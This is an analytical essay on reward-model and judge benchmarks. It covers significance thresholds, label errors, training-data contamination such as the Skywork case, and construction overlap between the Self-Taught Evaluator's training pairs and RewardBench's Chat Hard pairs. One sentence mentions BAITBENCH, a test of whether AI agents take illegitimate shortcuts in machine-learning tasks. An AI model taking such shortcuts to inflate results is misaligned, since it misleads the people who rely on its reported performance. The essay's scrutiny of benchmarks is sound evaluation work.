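| Chat | 358 | 96.6 | 0.96 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 84.2 | 1.71 |
| Safety | 740 | 91.5 | 1.03 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 81.0 | 1.12 |
| Overall | 2,985 | 88.3 | 0.62 |

The overall score is the mean of four sections, so its standard error is one quarter of the square root of the sum of the sections' squared standard errors, or 0.62 points. For two independent scores with the same error, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.62, or 0.88. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent threshold, about 1.7 points. If two judges were equally good, a larger gap would occur about one time in 20.

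Nvidia's scalar reward model scored 88.8, but its half-point lead over the self-taught judge is too small to distinguish from chance. The self-taught judge leads GPT-4, whose four-section mean is 85.9, by 2.4 points. That exceeds the significance threshold, which GPT-4's slightly larger error raises to 1.8 points. The judge's 12.3-point gain over its seed model is far beyond chance.

The judge trained on human labels for one round scored 85.6, which is 2.7 points lower, and that gap also passes. When both judges are trained for the same number of rounds, the gap doesn't pass after either one round or four. After one round, the human-label judge leads by 1.7 points, just short of the 1.9 needed at those scores. After four rounds, the self-taught judge leads by only 0.7. These scores therefore don't show that one kind of label works better than the other.

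These thresholds are, if anything, a little low, because the 984 code pairs are 164 problems translated into six languages, and a judge that misses a bug in Python may well miss it in Java. If each problem counted only once, the threshold for the GPT-4 comparison would rise to about 2.0 points, still slightly below the 2.4-point lead.

The differences within sections are much clearer. The self-taught judge scores 9.9 points higher than GPT-4 in Chat Hard and 5.9 points lower in Reasoning. Chance is a poor explanation for either gap, so the two judges differ in ability, with each stronger in one section.

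A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily separate judges better. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, and three of its six equally weighted domains have fewer than 200 each. For the leader, which scores 84.1, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 1.1 points and a threshold of about 3. The leader's margin exceeds that threshold over third place (80.5) but not over second (82.1).

### Why a paired test is sharper

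The formula for independent scores ignores the fact that both judges see the same pairs and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired test uses only the pairs on which exactly one judge is right. If judge A alone is right on b of the n pairs, and judge B alone on c, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

If judge A gets 880 of 1,000 pairs right and judge B gets 860, the formula for independent samples gives the 2-point gap a standard error of 1.5 points, so the gap is not significant at the 95 percent level. But if both judges scored the same pairs, and A alone is right on 50 of them and B alone on 30, the paired standard error is 0.9 points and the gap is significant.

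A paired test needs each judge's verdict on every pair, and papers usually print only totals. But the section scores are enough to show that the half-point gap between the self-taught judge and Nvidia's model would not be statistically significant in such a test. Nvidia's model is 9.7 points ahead in Reasoning and 5.3 behind in Chat, so the two must disagree on many pairs. Even with the fewest disagreements those scores allow, the overall gap would have to exceed about 0.8 points to be significant.

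Scores also vary with the order of the answers, even when the pairs stay the same. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in five different ways and got scores from 88.3 to 88.9. Nvidia's 88.8 falls within that range, so the choice of shuffle would determine whether their judge ranked above or below it. Always putting the chosen answer first rather than last had a much larger effect, a difference of 5.6 points, which is more than three times the 1.7-point threshold. A single shuffled score for another judge, such as GPT-4, doesn't show how much answer order affects that judge.

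### Wrong labels in RewardBench and its successors

Lambert and colleagues checked their pairs by hand, under instructions to keep fewer pairs rather than include contradictory ones, but some errors remained. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give an example from the MT-Bench part of Chat Hard, where the labels come from old GPT-4 grades. The prompt is about business etiquette in Japan, and the chosen answer includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The rejected answer gives ordinary advice about hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

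Land and Bikel used the verdicts of 114 models on nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks to look for label errors. They first estimated each model's general ability. For each item, they then fitted two curves relating ability to the chance of agreeing with the label, one assuming that an ideal model would always agree and the other that it never would. When the second curve fit better, meaning that agreement fell as models got stronger, they flagged the label as suspect.

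| Benchmark section | Items examined | Suspect labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 280 | 26 | 9.3% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 443 | 41 | 9.3% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 583 | 15 | 2.6% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,346 | 4 | 0.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 380 | 37 | 9.7% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 112 | 23 | 20.5% |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 149 | 13 | 8.7% |
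| RewardBench 2, Safety | 337 | 24 | 7.1% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 407 | 42 | 10.3% |

If all the suspect RewardBench labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 95 with the four sections weighted equally. The actual ceiling is probably a little higher, because some of those labels may be right. GPT-5.4, after reading other models' arguments for both answers, classed 81 percent of the suspect items across all seven benchmarks as mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3 percent of the rest. The method used to flag suspect labels can also mistake an error shared by strong models for a bad label. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test whose answers experts had checked. A ceiling of 95 or 96 seems a fair estimate.

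INF-ORM's 95.1 was therefore already about the highest score that good judgment alone could earn, and 97.8 is above that limit. The 2.7-point difference is too large to be sampling error, but better judgment can't explain all of it. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size agreed with 78 percent of the suspect labels on preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38 percent. This is one reason to suspect contamination.

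The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 88.3, well below this ceiling, so RewardBench as a whole still had room to measure improvement, but its Chat section had little. The seed model scored 97.6 in Chat before any training, which left at most 2.4 points to gain there and 0.6 overall. That score means about nine misses in 358 pairs, so the seed model must have agreed with at least 17 of the 26 suspect labels. Some of its success in Chat may therefore come from preferring the same flawed answers as the labels, and the 91.3 of Nvidia's scalar model doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. Most of the remaining room was in Reasoning, where nearly all the labels are sound and the self-taught judge scored only 81.0.

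The successors to RewardBench also have suspect labels. RewardBench 2 has a larger share of them than the original, and the hard chat section of RM-Bench is the worst, with 112 suspect labels out of 360. That section pairs a terse correct answer with a detailed flawed one to catch judges that reward style. Sometimes the terse answer is useless, such as a one-sentence summary in reply to a request for a recipe, and a sensible judge is marked wrong for preferring the detailed one.

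The number of labels found to be wrong also depends on who checks them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors among 450 suspicious labels. At least two of the three models that checked the labels agreed on only 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. An audit of subjective pairs can therefore count disagreements as errors, so label-error ceilings for chat are less certain than those for math or code.

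### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

A benchmark that can't rank the best judges may still identify a bad one. Before training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 58.9 in Chat Hard, not far above guessing, and label error couldn't plausibly explain a score that low. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores generally had higher averages on seven newer tests, but models scoring above 90 weren't consistently better on those tests than models scoring about 80.

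*RewardBench 2* reports a similar result for trained policies. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies when they suited the training setup. It concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. These were ordinary scalar reward models, so applying the finding to self-taught judges is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

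RewardBench is useful as a minimum test for judges, and the Self-Taught Evaluator passes it. Passing is weaker evidence for the claim that it "matches" other models, because two judges can both pass and still differ in ways that matter, as the Self-Taught Evaluator and Nvidia's model do in Reasoning. The scores of later self-taught judges are even harder to interpret. EvalPlanner's 93.9 and J1's 93.3 are too close to rank, and both are within about two points of the ceiling set by label errors.

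## Benchmark data in training and in model selection

A judge can also score close to the ceiling because its developers used the benchmark while building it. They can train on the benchmark's prompts, and paraphrased prompts can have much the same effect as exact copies. They can also keep the benchmark out of the training data but use it to decide which version of a model to publish. Suppose they save ten checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training), score each on RewardBench and report the best score. That score includes some luck, because they chose the checkpoint for doing well on those particular pairs. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also treats repeated testing on one held-out set as a form of contamination.

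### Matching word sequences

The usual check for copied text is n-gram matching, which flags a training prompt if it shares a run of n consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. Suppose a benchmark prompt is "How many ways can six people sit around a circular table?" With n set to seven, the filter flags any training prompt that contains this question. It also flags "How many ways can six people sit in a row of eight chairs?", a different problem with the same first seven words. But it misses "Six guests take seats at a round table; count the arrangements", the same problem reworded. Setting n to 13 removes the false alarm, but the original question has only 11 words, so the filter would miss even an exact copy.

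Multiple-choice questions that appear in both a benchmark and the training data are especially easy for text matching to miss. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang points out that shuffling the options, or writing "a." in place of "A)", can prevent a match.

### The Skywork training set

In September 2024, Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs and trained two scalar reward models on them. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8. RewardBench's first author, Nathan Lambert, then found benchmark prompts in the training set and posted the evidence on GitHub, as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script looked for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, so seven consecutive shared words were enough for a match. The closest match was a long prompt that sets up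 a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning, math | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Reasoning, code | 984 | 297 | 30% |

These shares are upper limits because the script searches six parts of the training set separately and counts a benchmark prompt once for each part that contains a match. The code matches probably come from the same fifty or so problems, since each of the six programming languages has between 44 and 53 matches.

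Lambert traced the contamination to Magpie Ultra, which supplied about a third of Skywork's pairs. The Magpie method generates prompts without human writers. Developers give a chat model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and the model continues with something a user might write. Magpie Ultra used Llama 3.1 405B, so Llama had generated the prompts that matched RewardBench.

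Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, but he did not establish where each one came from. Some of the overlap may have arisen because the LLMBar test set, which makes up most of Chat Hard, took some of its prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set.

The case shows that a self-taught judge's training data can be contaminated even if no one opens the benchmark. A model that has memorized test prompts can reproduce them as seemingly new prompts when it generates its own training data. The Self-Taught Evaluator is less exposed to this than a Magpie-style judge would be, because its original prompts came from WildChat users. But Mixtral wrote the answers and the altered prompts, and WildChat users may well have pasted in well-known test questions.

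### Scores before and after cleaning

In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork report that they removed the roughly 5,000 matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models with the same settings. A later paper by Liu and colleagues gives scores for the old and new versions on newer benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
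| RewardBench | 93.8 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning only | 96.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| RM-Bench | 68.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 64.7 |
| JudgeBench | 65.2 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 62.9 |

Both models scored slightly higher on RewardBench after cleaning. If memorized prompts had inflated the original scores, cleaning should have lowered them, above all in Reasoning, where most of the matches were. RewardBench 2 serves as a control because it uses unseen human prompts, so overlap with the first RewardBench shouldn't help. Scores on RewardBench 2 fell slightly. The changes in overall score on both benchmarks are small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that the overlap helped. The 8B model's seven-point drop on RM-Bench shows how much a score can change when developers retrain on slightly different data.

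Skywork's cleaning removed pairs only from Magpie Ultra, so 460 of the 673 benchmark matches that Lambert's script had found in the original set remained. Liu and colleagues also tried removing every pair with a matching prompt, and the results hardly changed. They suspected that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, which would explain the small improvement, but they left the question open.

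A more basic reason for the lack of inflation is that only the prompts overlapped. Llama wrote both answers in each Magpie pair, and ArmoRM's scores determined which one was chosen. A model trained on these pairs would have seen the benchmark's question without its two answers or its label. Training on complete test items can inflate scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) mixed three copies of six whole reasoning benchmarks into a small model's training data. The model's average score was 10.8 points higher than that of a model trained on a similar amount of clean data.

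Liu and colleagues also ran the script on Preference 700K, a widely used collection of about 700,000 pairs, and found 800 benchmark matches, more than in Skywork's training set. ArmoRM's developers trained it on that collection, so some of its 2.5-point lead over the Self-Taught Evaluator may come from this overlap rather than from its labels. The Skywork retraining suggests that any such advantage is small.

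### The JudgeBench template test

The Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scored 97.8 on RewardBench also led the open models on six other benchmarks. Zhilin Wang was suspicious partly because of its result on one of these, JudgeBench, which consists of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, even though a scalar model writes no reasoning. Skywork had not released the training data, so Wang looked for an indirect test.

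JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions whose prompts all end by telling the model to repeat the letter of its chosen answer five times, as in KKKKK. This instruction only makes answers easier to extract automatically. Wang deleted it from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which still stated the chosen option. A reward model that judges the substance of the answers should score about the same after these changes.

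| Skywork reward model | Original items | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second series, Llama 3.1 8B, extended data | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Second series, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Second series, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Without the instruction, the top model's score fell by about 14 points and its siblings' scores by about 5. The top model was trained on the same 26 million pairs as the second model in the table, plus pairs that Skywork had first discarded and then reused with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The extra data seem to help by 5.8 points when the instruction is included, but without it the top model scores 3.2 points lower than the second model.

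Zhilin Wang concluded that the top model was substantially more overfitted to these questions than the others, but called the test imperfect and the evidence for contamination suggestive. However, every model lost about five points, including the first-series model, whose training data Skywork released a month before the JudgeBench paper appeared. That model is very unlikely to have memorized JudgeBench, so the edit itself probably lowers scores by a few points. A scalar model computes its score at the end of the answer, where five identical letters make the final choice very clear. The top model may just have learned to rely more on such cues, perhaps from other data in a similar format.

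The sample is also small. After the edit, the top model got a net 21 fewer questions right and its closest sibling a net 7 fewer. If the edit turned no wrong verdicts into right ones, the standard error of that 14-question difference would be √(21 + 7), or about 5.3 questions, and the difference would be significant. If it did correct some verdicts, the standard error would be larger and the result could be borderline.

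The test is consistent with Land and Bikel's finding that a model from this series matched far more of the suspect benchmark labels than other reward models did. Neither result shows how any overlap arose. Zhilin Wang also suggested that some of it may have come from the base model. In Skywork's results, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 6.5 points higher on average than the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B, with the same preference data.

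Skywork does not appear to have replied to the test directly, but the March 2026 version of the paper by Liu and colleagues describes its decontamination. They removed every training pair that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark prompt. They then searched for shared runs as short as five words, in the answers as well as the prompts, and used a large Qwen model to separate real overlaps from common phrases. It found no real overlaps. This check is much stricter than most, and the result is evidence against simple copying. The check could still miss a thorough paraphrase, because the Qwen model reviewed only items that already shared some wording with a benchmark.

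The same version reports that policies trained with the second model in the table outperformed those trained with Skywork's older reward models. This partly answers another of Zhilin Wang's complaints, that Skywork had shown no benefit in actual training. But the comparison leaves out the model that lost 14 points.

### Contamination and selection in self-taught judges

All the Skywork models in these tests are scalar reward models, so they show what can go wrong with a benchmark, but not that it went wrong for self-taught judges. The judges' papers contain less evidence. Whitehouse and colleagues took J1's training pairs from EvalPlanner, and in describing the data they explain its sources and construction but mention no check for overlap with the test sets.

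Such a check would have been useful for the math problems. J1's training pairs include problems from the MATH dataset, and two of its test sets also draw on MATH, PPE Correctness and RewardBench (through OpenAI's PRM800K). MATH has separate training and test portions, so J1's training and test data may not share any questions. The larger J1 model improved on its starting model by 12.9 points on PPE's MATH questions and by 4.7 to 6.9 points on the other subjects, but the smaller J1 model gained more on general knowledge than on math. Practice at judging math answers could explain the larger model's gain on math even if no test questions leaked into training.

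Whitehouse and colleagues state that they chose their J1 models by overall accuracy on RewardBench, one of the benchmarks on which they then report results. For the Self-Taught Evaluator and EvalPlanner, the developers chose checkpoints using held-out synthetic pairs instead, which also avoids human preference labels. Choosing by RewardBench weakens the "without human labels" claim a little, since people checked the benchmark's pairs by hand and J1's developers used its labels to select models.

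Selection on RewardBench probably had little effect on J1's score there. A RewardBench score of around 93 percent has a standard error of about half a point. If ten checkpoints were equally good and made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would be about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.8 points, above their average. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller. It can't explain J1's lead of more than six points over GPT-4o. J1's results on the other benchmarks are better evidence because they weren't used in the selection.

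Developers can also let a benchmark influence their training method. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to compare ways of writing rejected answers and different sources of prompts, so it may have affected the design of the Self-Taught Evaluator even though they did not use it to choose the checkpoint. At Skywork, Liu and colleagues refined their 2024 training set further and reached 96.8 with the 27B model. They did not release that version, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Their later advice on budgeting is less cautious. They suggest that developers track benchmark scores as they add data and stop paying for more once the gains become small, which makes the benchmark part of the training procedure.

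### Recent filters and private test sets

More papers now report decontamination, but their figures are hard to compare. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a judging method that learns written criteria from preference pairs. It reports comparing 38,459 HelpSteer3 examples with its four test benchmarks, including RewardBench, and removing 1,868 (4.86 percent) with a 13-word filter. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports removing only 27 of 12,999 prompts (about 0.2 percent) after comparing them with writing and instruction-following benchmarks. Its filter ignored generic wording and flagged a prompt only if it was an exact copy or shared a detail such as a title or a named person. A low removal rate can therefore mean clean data or a narrow filter, and a high one can include many false alarms. In Skywork's 13-word check,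 about 23 percent of the flagged examples turned out to be harmless.

Other researchers try to choose tests that training data are unlikely to contain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which introduces another reward-model benchmark, draws on the validation portions of existing datasets because developers usually leave those out of training. It also describes contamination as a concern for RewardBench and RM-Bench. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists further options, including encrypting test files and adding canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find benchmark files in their data and remove them. These measures protect against accidental contamination but do little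 to stop a developer who wants to cheat. Canary strings also don't help when a model rewrites a memorized prompt and leaves the string out.

Zhilin Wang mainly proposes keeping some test sets private, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboard. Wang also wants leaderboards to show whether a model's developers have released its training data. Lambert had added a warning to RewardBench's leaderboard for models known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork set, but such a warning penalizes only developers who publish their data. Wang compares the result to a used-car market, where buyers can't see defects and honest sellers eventually leave.

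A private benchmark would prevent most direct copying and would have made a result like Skywork's 97.8 much easier to interpret. Developers could still tune their models to it by submitting many versions and keeping the best, unless its owners limited the number of attempts. Secrecy also makes labeling errors harder to find. Land and Bikel could identify suspect labels in RewardBench because its pairs were public. With a private test set, the owners would have to do that work.

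## Training pairs built the same way as benchmark pairs

Training pairs and benchmark pairs have construction overlap when developers make both by the same procedure, even if the two sets share no text. A judge can then learn to spot the flaw that the procedure puts into rejected answers, and its benchmark score will overstate how well it spots other flaws. A filter for copied prompts can't detect this overlap. The Self-Taught Evaluator is a clear case, because its training pairs closely resemble about half of the pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

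### How LLMBar builds its pairs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), Zeng, Yu and colleagues describe how they built LLMBar, the source of most Chat Hard pairs. LLMBar tests whether a judge notices when an otherwise good-looking answer ignores the instruction. Its Natural set has 100 pairs from older preference data, which they corrected by hand. The other 319 pairs are adversarial and form four subsets.

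For each pair in the Neighbor subset (134 pairs), Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and searched the same dataset for the most similar one below a set similarity limit, so that the two still asked for different things. The chosen answer was a weak model's reply to the original instruction, generated by an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. The rejected answer was the dataset's own reply to the neighboring instruction. A stronger writer (a person, ChatGPT, or an older OpenAI model) produced that reply, so it tends to read better while answering the wrong question.

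For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 usually just swapped one phrase for a related one. For example, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry". For GPTOut (47 pairs), the researchers asked GPT-4 for an unhelpful answer that looks correct. They wrote the last subset, Manual (46 pairs), themselves.

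Zeng and colleagues then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each adversarial candidate pair in both orders, and threw out the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the surviving pairs by hand and repaired some. In one Neighbor pair, the weak model had given the surface area of a cube with sides of 4 as 144, so they changed the answer to 96 and kept the pair. Expert annotators who had not built the set agreed with each other on 94 percent of a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs.

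### The same method in the training data

Wang and colleagues prompted Mixtral to write a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the user's. This wording is much like that of the GPTInst prompt, "highly relevant to but different from the given input". Both prompts are meant to lead to an answer that suits the new instruction and fails the original one.

Suppose a user asks why ice floats on water. The chosen answer is "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." The rejected answer was written for a related prompt, which asks why oil floats on water. It explains clearly that oil is less dense than water and that the two don't mix because water molecules attract one another more strongly than they attract oil. This pair could belong to GPTInst or to the Self-Taught Evaluator's training set.

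The two sources do differ in who writes the answers and in what happens to a pair afterwards.

| | LLMBar Neighbor | LLMBar GPTInst | Self-Taught Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the related prompt | Search of the same dataset | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
| Writer of the chosen answer | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B or the dataset's own answer | Mixtral |
| Writer of the rejected answer | ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model or a person | ChatGPT | Mixtral |
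| Automatic filter | Drops pairs that ChatGPT mostly judges correctly | Same | Drops pairs that the judge gets wrong in all 15 attempts |
| Check by people | Yes | Yes | No |

LLMBar filters for pairs that mislead a judge, while Wang and colleagues keep the pairs their judge can get right, so the benchmark pairs should be harder than the training pairs. Mixtral writes both answers in a training pair, so good writing gives little hint about which is better, but in LLMBar the better-written answer is often the wrong one. Still, a judge that learns from the training pairs to ignore polish and check the answer against the prompt has learned most of what it needs for these subsets.

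Checking whether an answer addresses the prompt is a useful skill, so a gain on these pairs is a real improvement. But it may not extend to detecting other failings, such as false statements or broken code. Wang and colleagues cite LLMBar as an earlier use of synthetic data in evaluation, but they don't discuss the resemblance when they interpret their Chat Hard scores. They do note that training data generally improve scores in the RewardBench categories most similar to the data.

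### How much of the score is at stake

Neighbor and GPTInst together have 226 pairs, or 7.6 percent of RewardBench's total, but they are worth 12.4 of the 100 points because the sections are weighted equally. Lambert and colleagues list subset scores for the Self-Taught Evaluator's seed model and for GPT-4.

| Chat Hard subset | Pairs | Llama-3-70B-Instruct (seed) | GPT-4, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
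| MT-Bench | 37 | 81.1 | 83.8 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 32.5 | 56.7 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 71.3 | 87.2 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 55.4 | 76.1 |
| All of Chat Hard | 456 | 58.9 | 74.3 |

The seed does worse than guessing on Neighbor, probably because it tends to pick the better-written answer. If it just guessed instead, it would get about 23 more pairs right and gain 1.3 points overall.

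Wang and colleagues report only the section total for the trained judge, 84.2, but that is enough to limit how much of its gain could have come from the overlapping subsets, Neighbor and GPTInst. The seed is right on about 96 of the 226 pairs in those subsets and 172 of the other 230. The trained judge is right on about 384 of all 456, or 115 more than the seed. Getting all the other 230 right would add only 58, so at least 57 must come from Neighbor and GPTInst. At most, all 115 do, assuming the judge got no worse on the other pairs. The two subsets therefore supplied between 3.1 and 6.3 points of the 12.3-point overall gain over the seed.

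These limits describe where the gain fell, but a judge that had improved at everything would gain on these pairs too. Construction overlap could therefore have caused anywhere from zero to about 6.3 points of the gain. A score for each subset would narrow the limits on where the gain fell, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Even if overlap caused the full 6.3 points, about 6 points of the gain come from elsewhere in the benchmark, mostly from Safety, so the conclusion that training improved the judge still holds.

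The 2.4-point lead over GPT-4 is much more fragile. If the overlap accounts for as few as 11 extra correct pairs, the lead is no longer statistically significant, and if it accounts for 44, the lead disappears.

GPT-4 could also have done better on these pairs without any training. Zeng and colleagues added a few rules to the prompt of an earlier version of GPT-4, starting with one that put following the instruction ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and detail. Its accuracy rose from 64.2 to 78.7 percent on Neighbor and from 76.6 to 86.4 percent on GPTInst, but only from 93.5 to 95.5 percent on Natural. On the 226 Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, that is about 28 more correct answers. The same improvement in the January 2024 version would add 1.6 points to its RewardBench score, or two-thirds of the self-taught judge's lead. The gain from these rules also suggests that much of the difficulty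 lies in what a judge prioritizes, which training on 20,000 similar pairs could easily change.

The scores from round to round fit this explanation, since more training on pairs of this type mainly improved Chat Hard, the section that contains similar pairs. Between the first and fifth rounds, the judge's Chat Hard score rose from 69.0 to 84.2, which added 3.8 of the 4.4 points gained overall. Safety added 1.5 points, while Chat and Reasoning each subtracted about 0.4.

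### Results with other training data

The judges that Wang and colleagues trained on other data make the results harder to interpret. The HelpSteer2 judge is the most informative comparison, because HelpSteer2's worse answers were not made by replying to a different prompt.

| Chat Hard score | Synthetic pairs | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Round 2 | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| Round 3 | 79.1 | 74.2 |
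| Round 4 | 80.3 | 77.2 |

After four rounds, training on the human-labeled HelpSteer2 data had raised the Chat Hard score by 18.3 points, and training on the synthetic pairs had raised it by 21.4. By the same arithmetic as before, the HelpSteer2 judge must have got at least 25 more of the 226 overlapping pairs right than the seed did. A judge can therefore improve on those pairs without training on pairs built the same way. The synthetic pairs had no advantage after the first round, when one might expect the effect of direct training to show.

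If the difference after four rounds is taken at face value, the effect of the overlap is about 3 points in Chat Hard, or 0.8 overall, which is small enough to be chance. But HelpSteer2 may have helped in Chat Hard for a separate reason. Wang and colleagues combined its five ratings into one score that penalizes verbosity. This could have taught the judge to rate long answers lower, which would also help on LLMBar, where the rejected answer is often the longer one.

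The one-round experiments with other data sources allow a second comparison. Wang and colleagues say they made the coding pairs the same way as the reasoning pairs, but from different WildChat prompts.

| Training data | Rejected answer replies to a modified prompt | Prompts | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | – | – | 58.9 |
| WildChat, reasoning | Yes | General | 70.6 |
| WildChat, coding | Yes | Code | 55.9 |
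| HelpSteer2 | No | General | 70.0 |
| GSM8K | No | School math | 58.8 |
| Human preferences about harmlessness | No | Safety | 55.4 |

If practice with the construction were enough to raise the score, the coding pairs should have raised it too. The coding judge's 3-point fall could be chance, but its gap of nearly 15 points behind the reasoning judge is far too large for that. So the construction alone doesn't produce the gain. It might produce the gain when the prompts also resemble LLMBar's, which come from collections of general requests to chatbots. Learning to reject a good program that answers the wrong coding question may not help a judge with a question about ice and oil.

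Across the five datasets, the range of prompts predicts the Chat Hard score better than how the pairs were built. Both datasets with general prompts raise the score to about 70, while none of the datasets with narrow prompts raises it. This pattern is only suggestive, because each row is one run and single runs vary. For example, two of the one-round judges seem to have trained on reasoning data that Llama generated for itself, and they scored 66.0 and 70.6 in Chat Hard.

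The judge trained on deliberately bad answers to the same reasoning prompts comes closest to isolating the effect of how the pairs were built. It scored 3.1 points lower overall than the usual method, but achieved about 60 percent of the first-round gain over the seed, so at least that share of the gain doesn't depend on answers to modified prompts.

The missing points are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues give no section scores for this judge. If the whole loss fell in Chat Hard, that section's score would be about 57, no better than the seed's, and overlap would be the most likely explanation. A loss spread over all four sections would suggest that the pairs were worse. Zeng and colleagues' experience with GPTOut supports the second explanation. When they asked GPT-4 for a subtly unhelpful answer, it mostly wrote one that was either correct or obviously bad. When asked why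 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, it wrote that the number 4 was "playing a game of hide and seek". A judge learns little from rejecting an obviously bad answer, and a pair whose "bad" answer is correct has the wrong label. The comparison also includes some overlap, since GPTOut's 47 pairs, worth 2.6 points, come from the same kind of request.

### What a clean experiment would look like

A clean test would keep the prompts, the chosen answers, the number of pairs and the number of rounds fixed, and change only the method of producing the rejected answers. One judge would train on answers to modified prompts. Another would train on answers to the original prompt with a planted error, such as a wrong fact or a skipped condition. The two sets of pairs would have to be equally hard, which the experimenters could check by comparing the seed's accuracy on each set. Without this check, the comparison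 would have the same weakness as the one with deliberately bad answers.

The experimenters would then score Neighbor and GPTInst separately from the rest of RewardBench. If overlap explains the gain, the judge trained on modified prompts should lead clearly on the 226 pairs in those two subsets and nowhere else. If the judges improve by similar amounts on those pairs, the gain reflects better judging in general. The training should run for all five rounds, because the synthetic pairs showed an advantage over HelpSteer2 only after the first round. The experiment would also need several runs of each kind, since a 3-point difference in Chat Hard is only 14 pairs.

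The answer would also matter for later judges. EvalPlanner and J1 reuse Wang and colleagues' WildChat pairs, so their training data has the same overlap with Chat Hard. Their MATH pairs overlap more loosely with RewardBench's math pairs, which also set a correct solution against a model's wrong answer.

### The Focus subset of RewardBench 2

Moving to RewardBench 2 doesn't remove the overlap. Its Focus subset has 495 of the 1,865 prompts and is one of six equally weighted domains, so it accounts for 16.7 of the 100 points, more than Neighbor and GPTInst account for in the original benchmark.

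*RewardBench 2* states that Focus follows LLMBar's method. A language model rewrites a user's prompt with slight differences, and answers to the rewritten versions become the rejected answers. Each item has one ordinary answer and three rejected ones. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss the bombings' influence on postwar international relations, their environmental effects, and the shift in American public opinion.

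Focus is closer than LLMBar to the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs in several ways. RewardBench 2's developers checked the method by hand but not every item, and they describe no step that keeps only the pairs a judge gets wrong. They also drew answers from a pool of eight models, without requiring the chosen answer to come from a weaker one. About 70 percent of the benchmark's prompts are unreleased questions from WildChat users, and Wang and colleagues took their prompts from the released part of WildChat. The developers chose unreleased prompts to prevent copying, which should work, but a judge could still have been trained on the same kind of question with the same kind of wrong answer.

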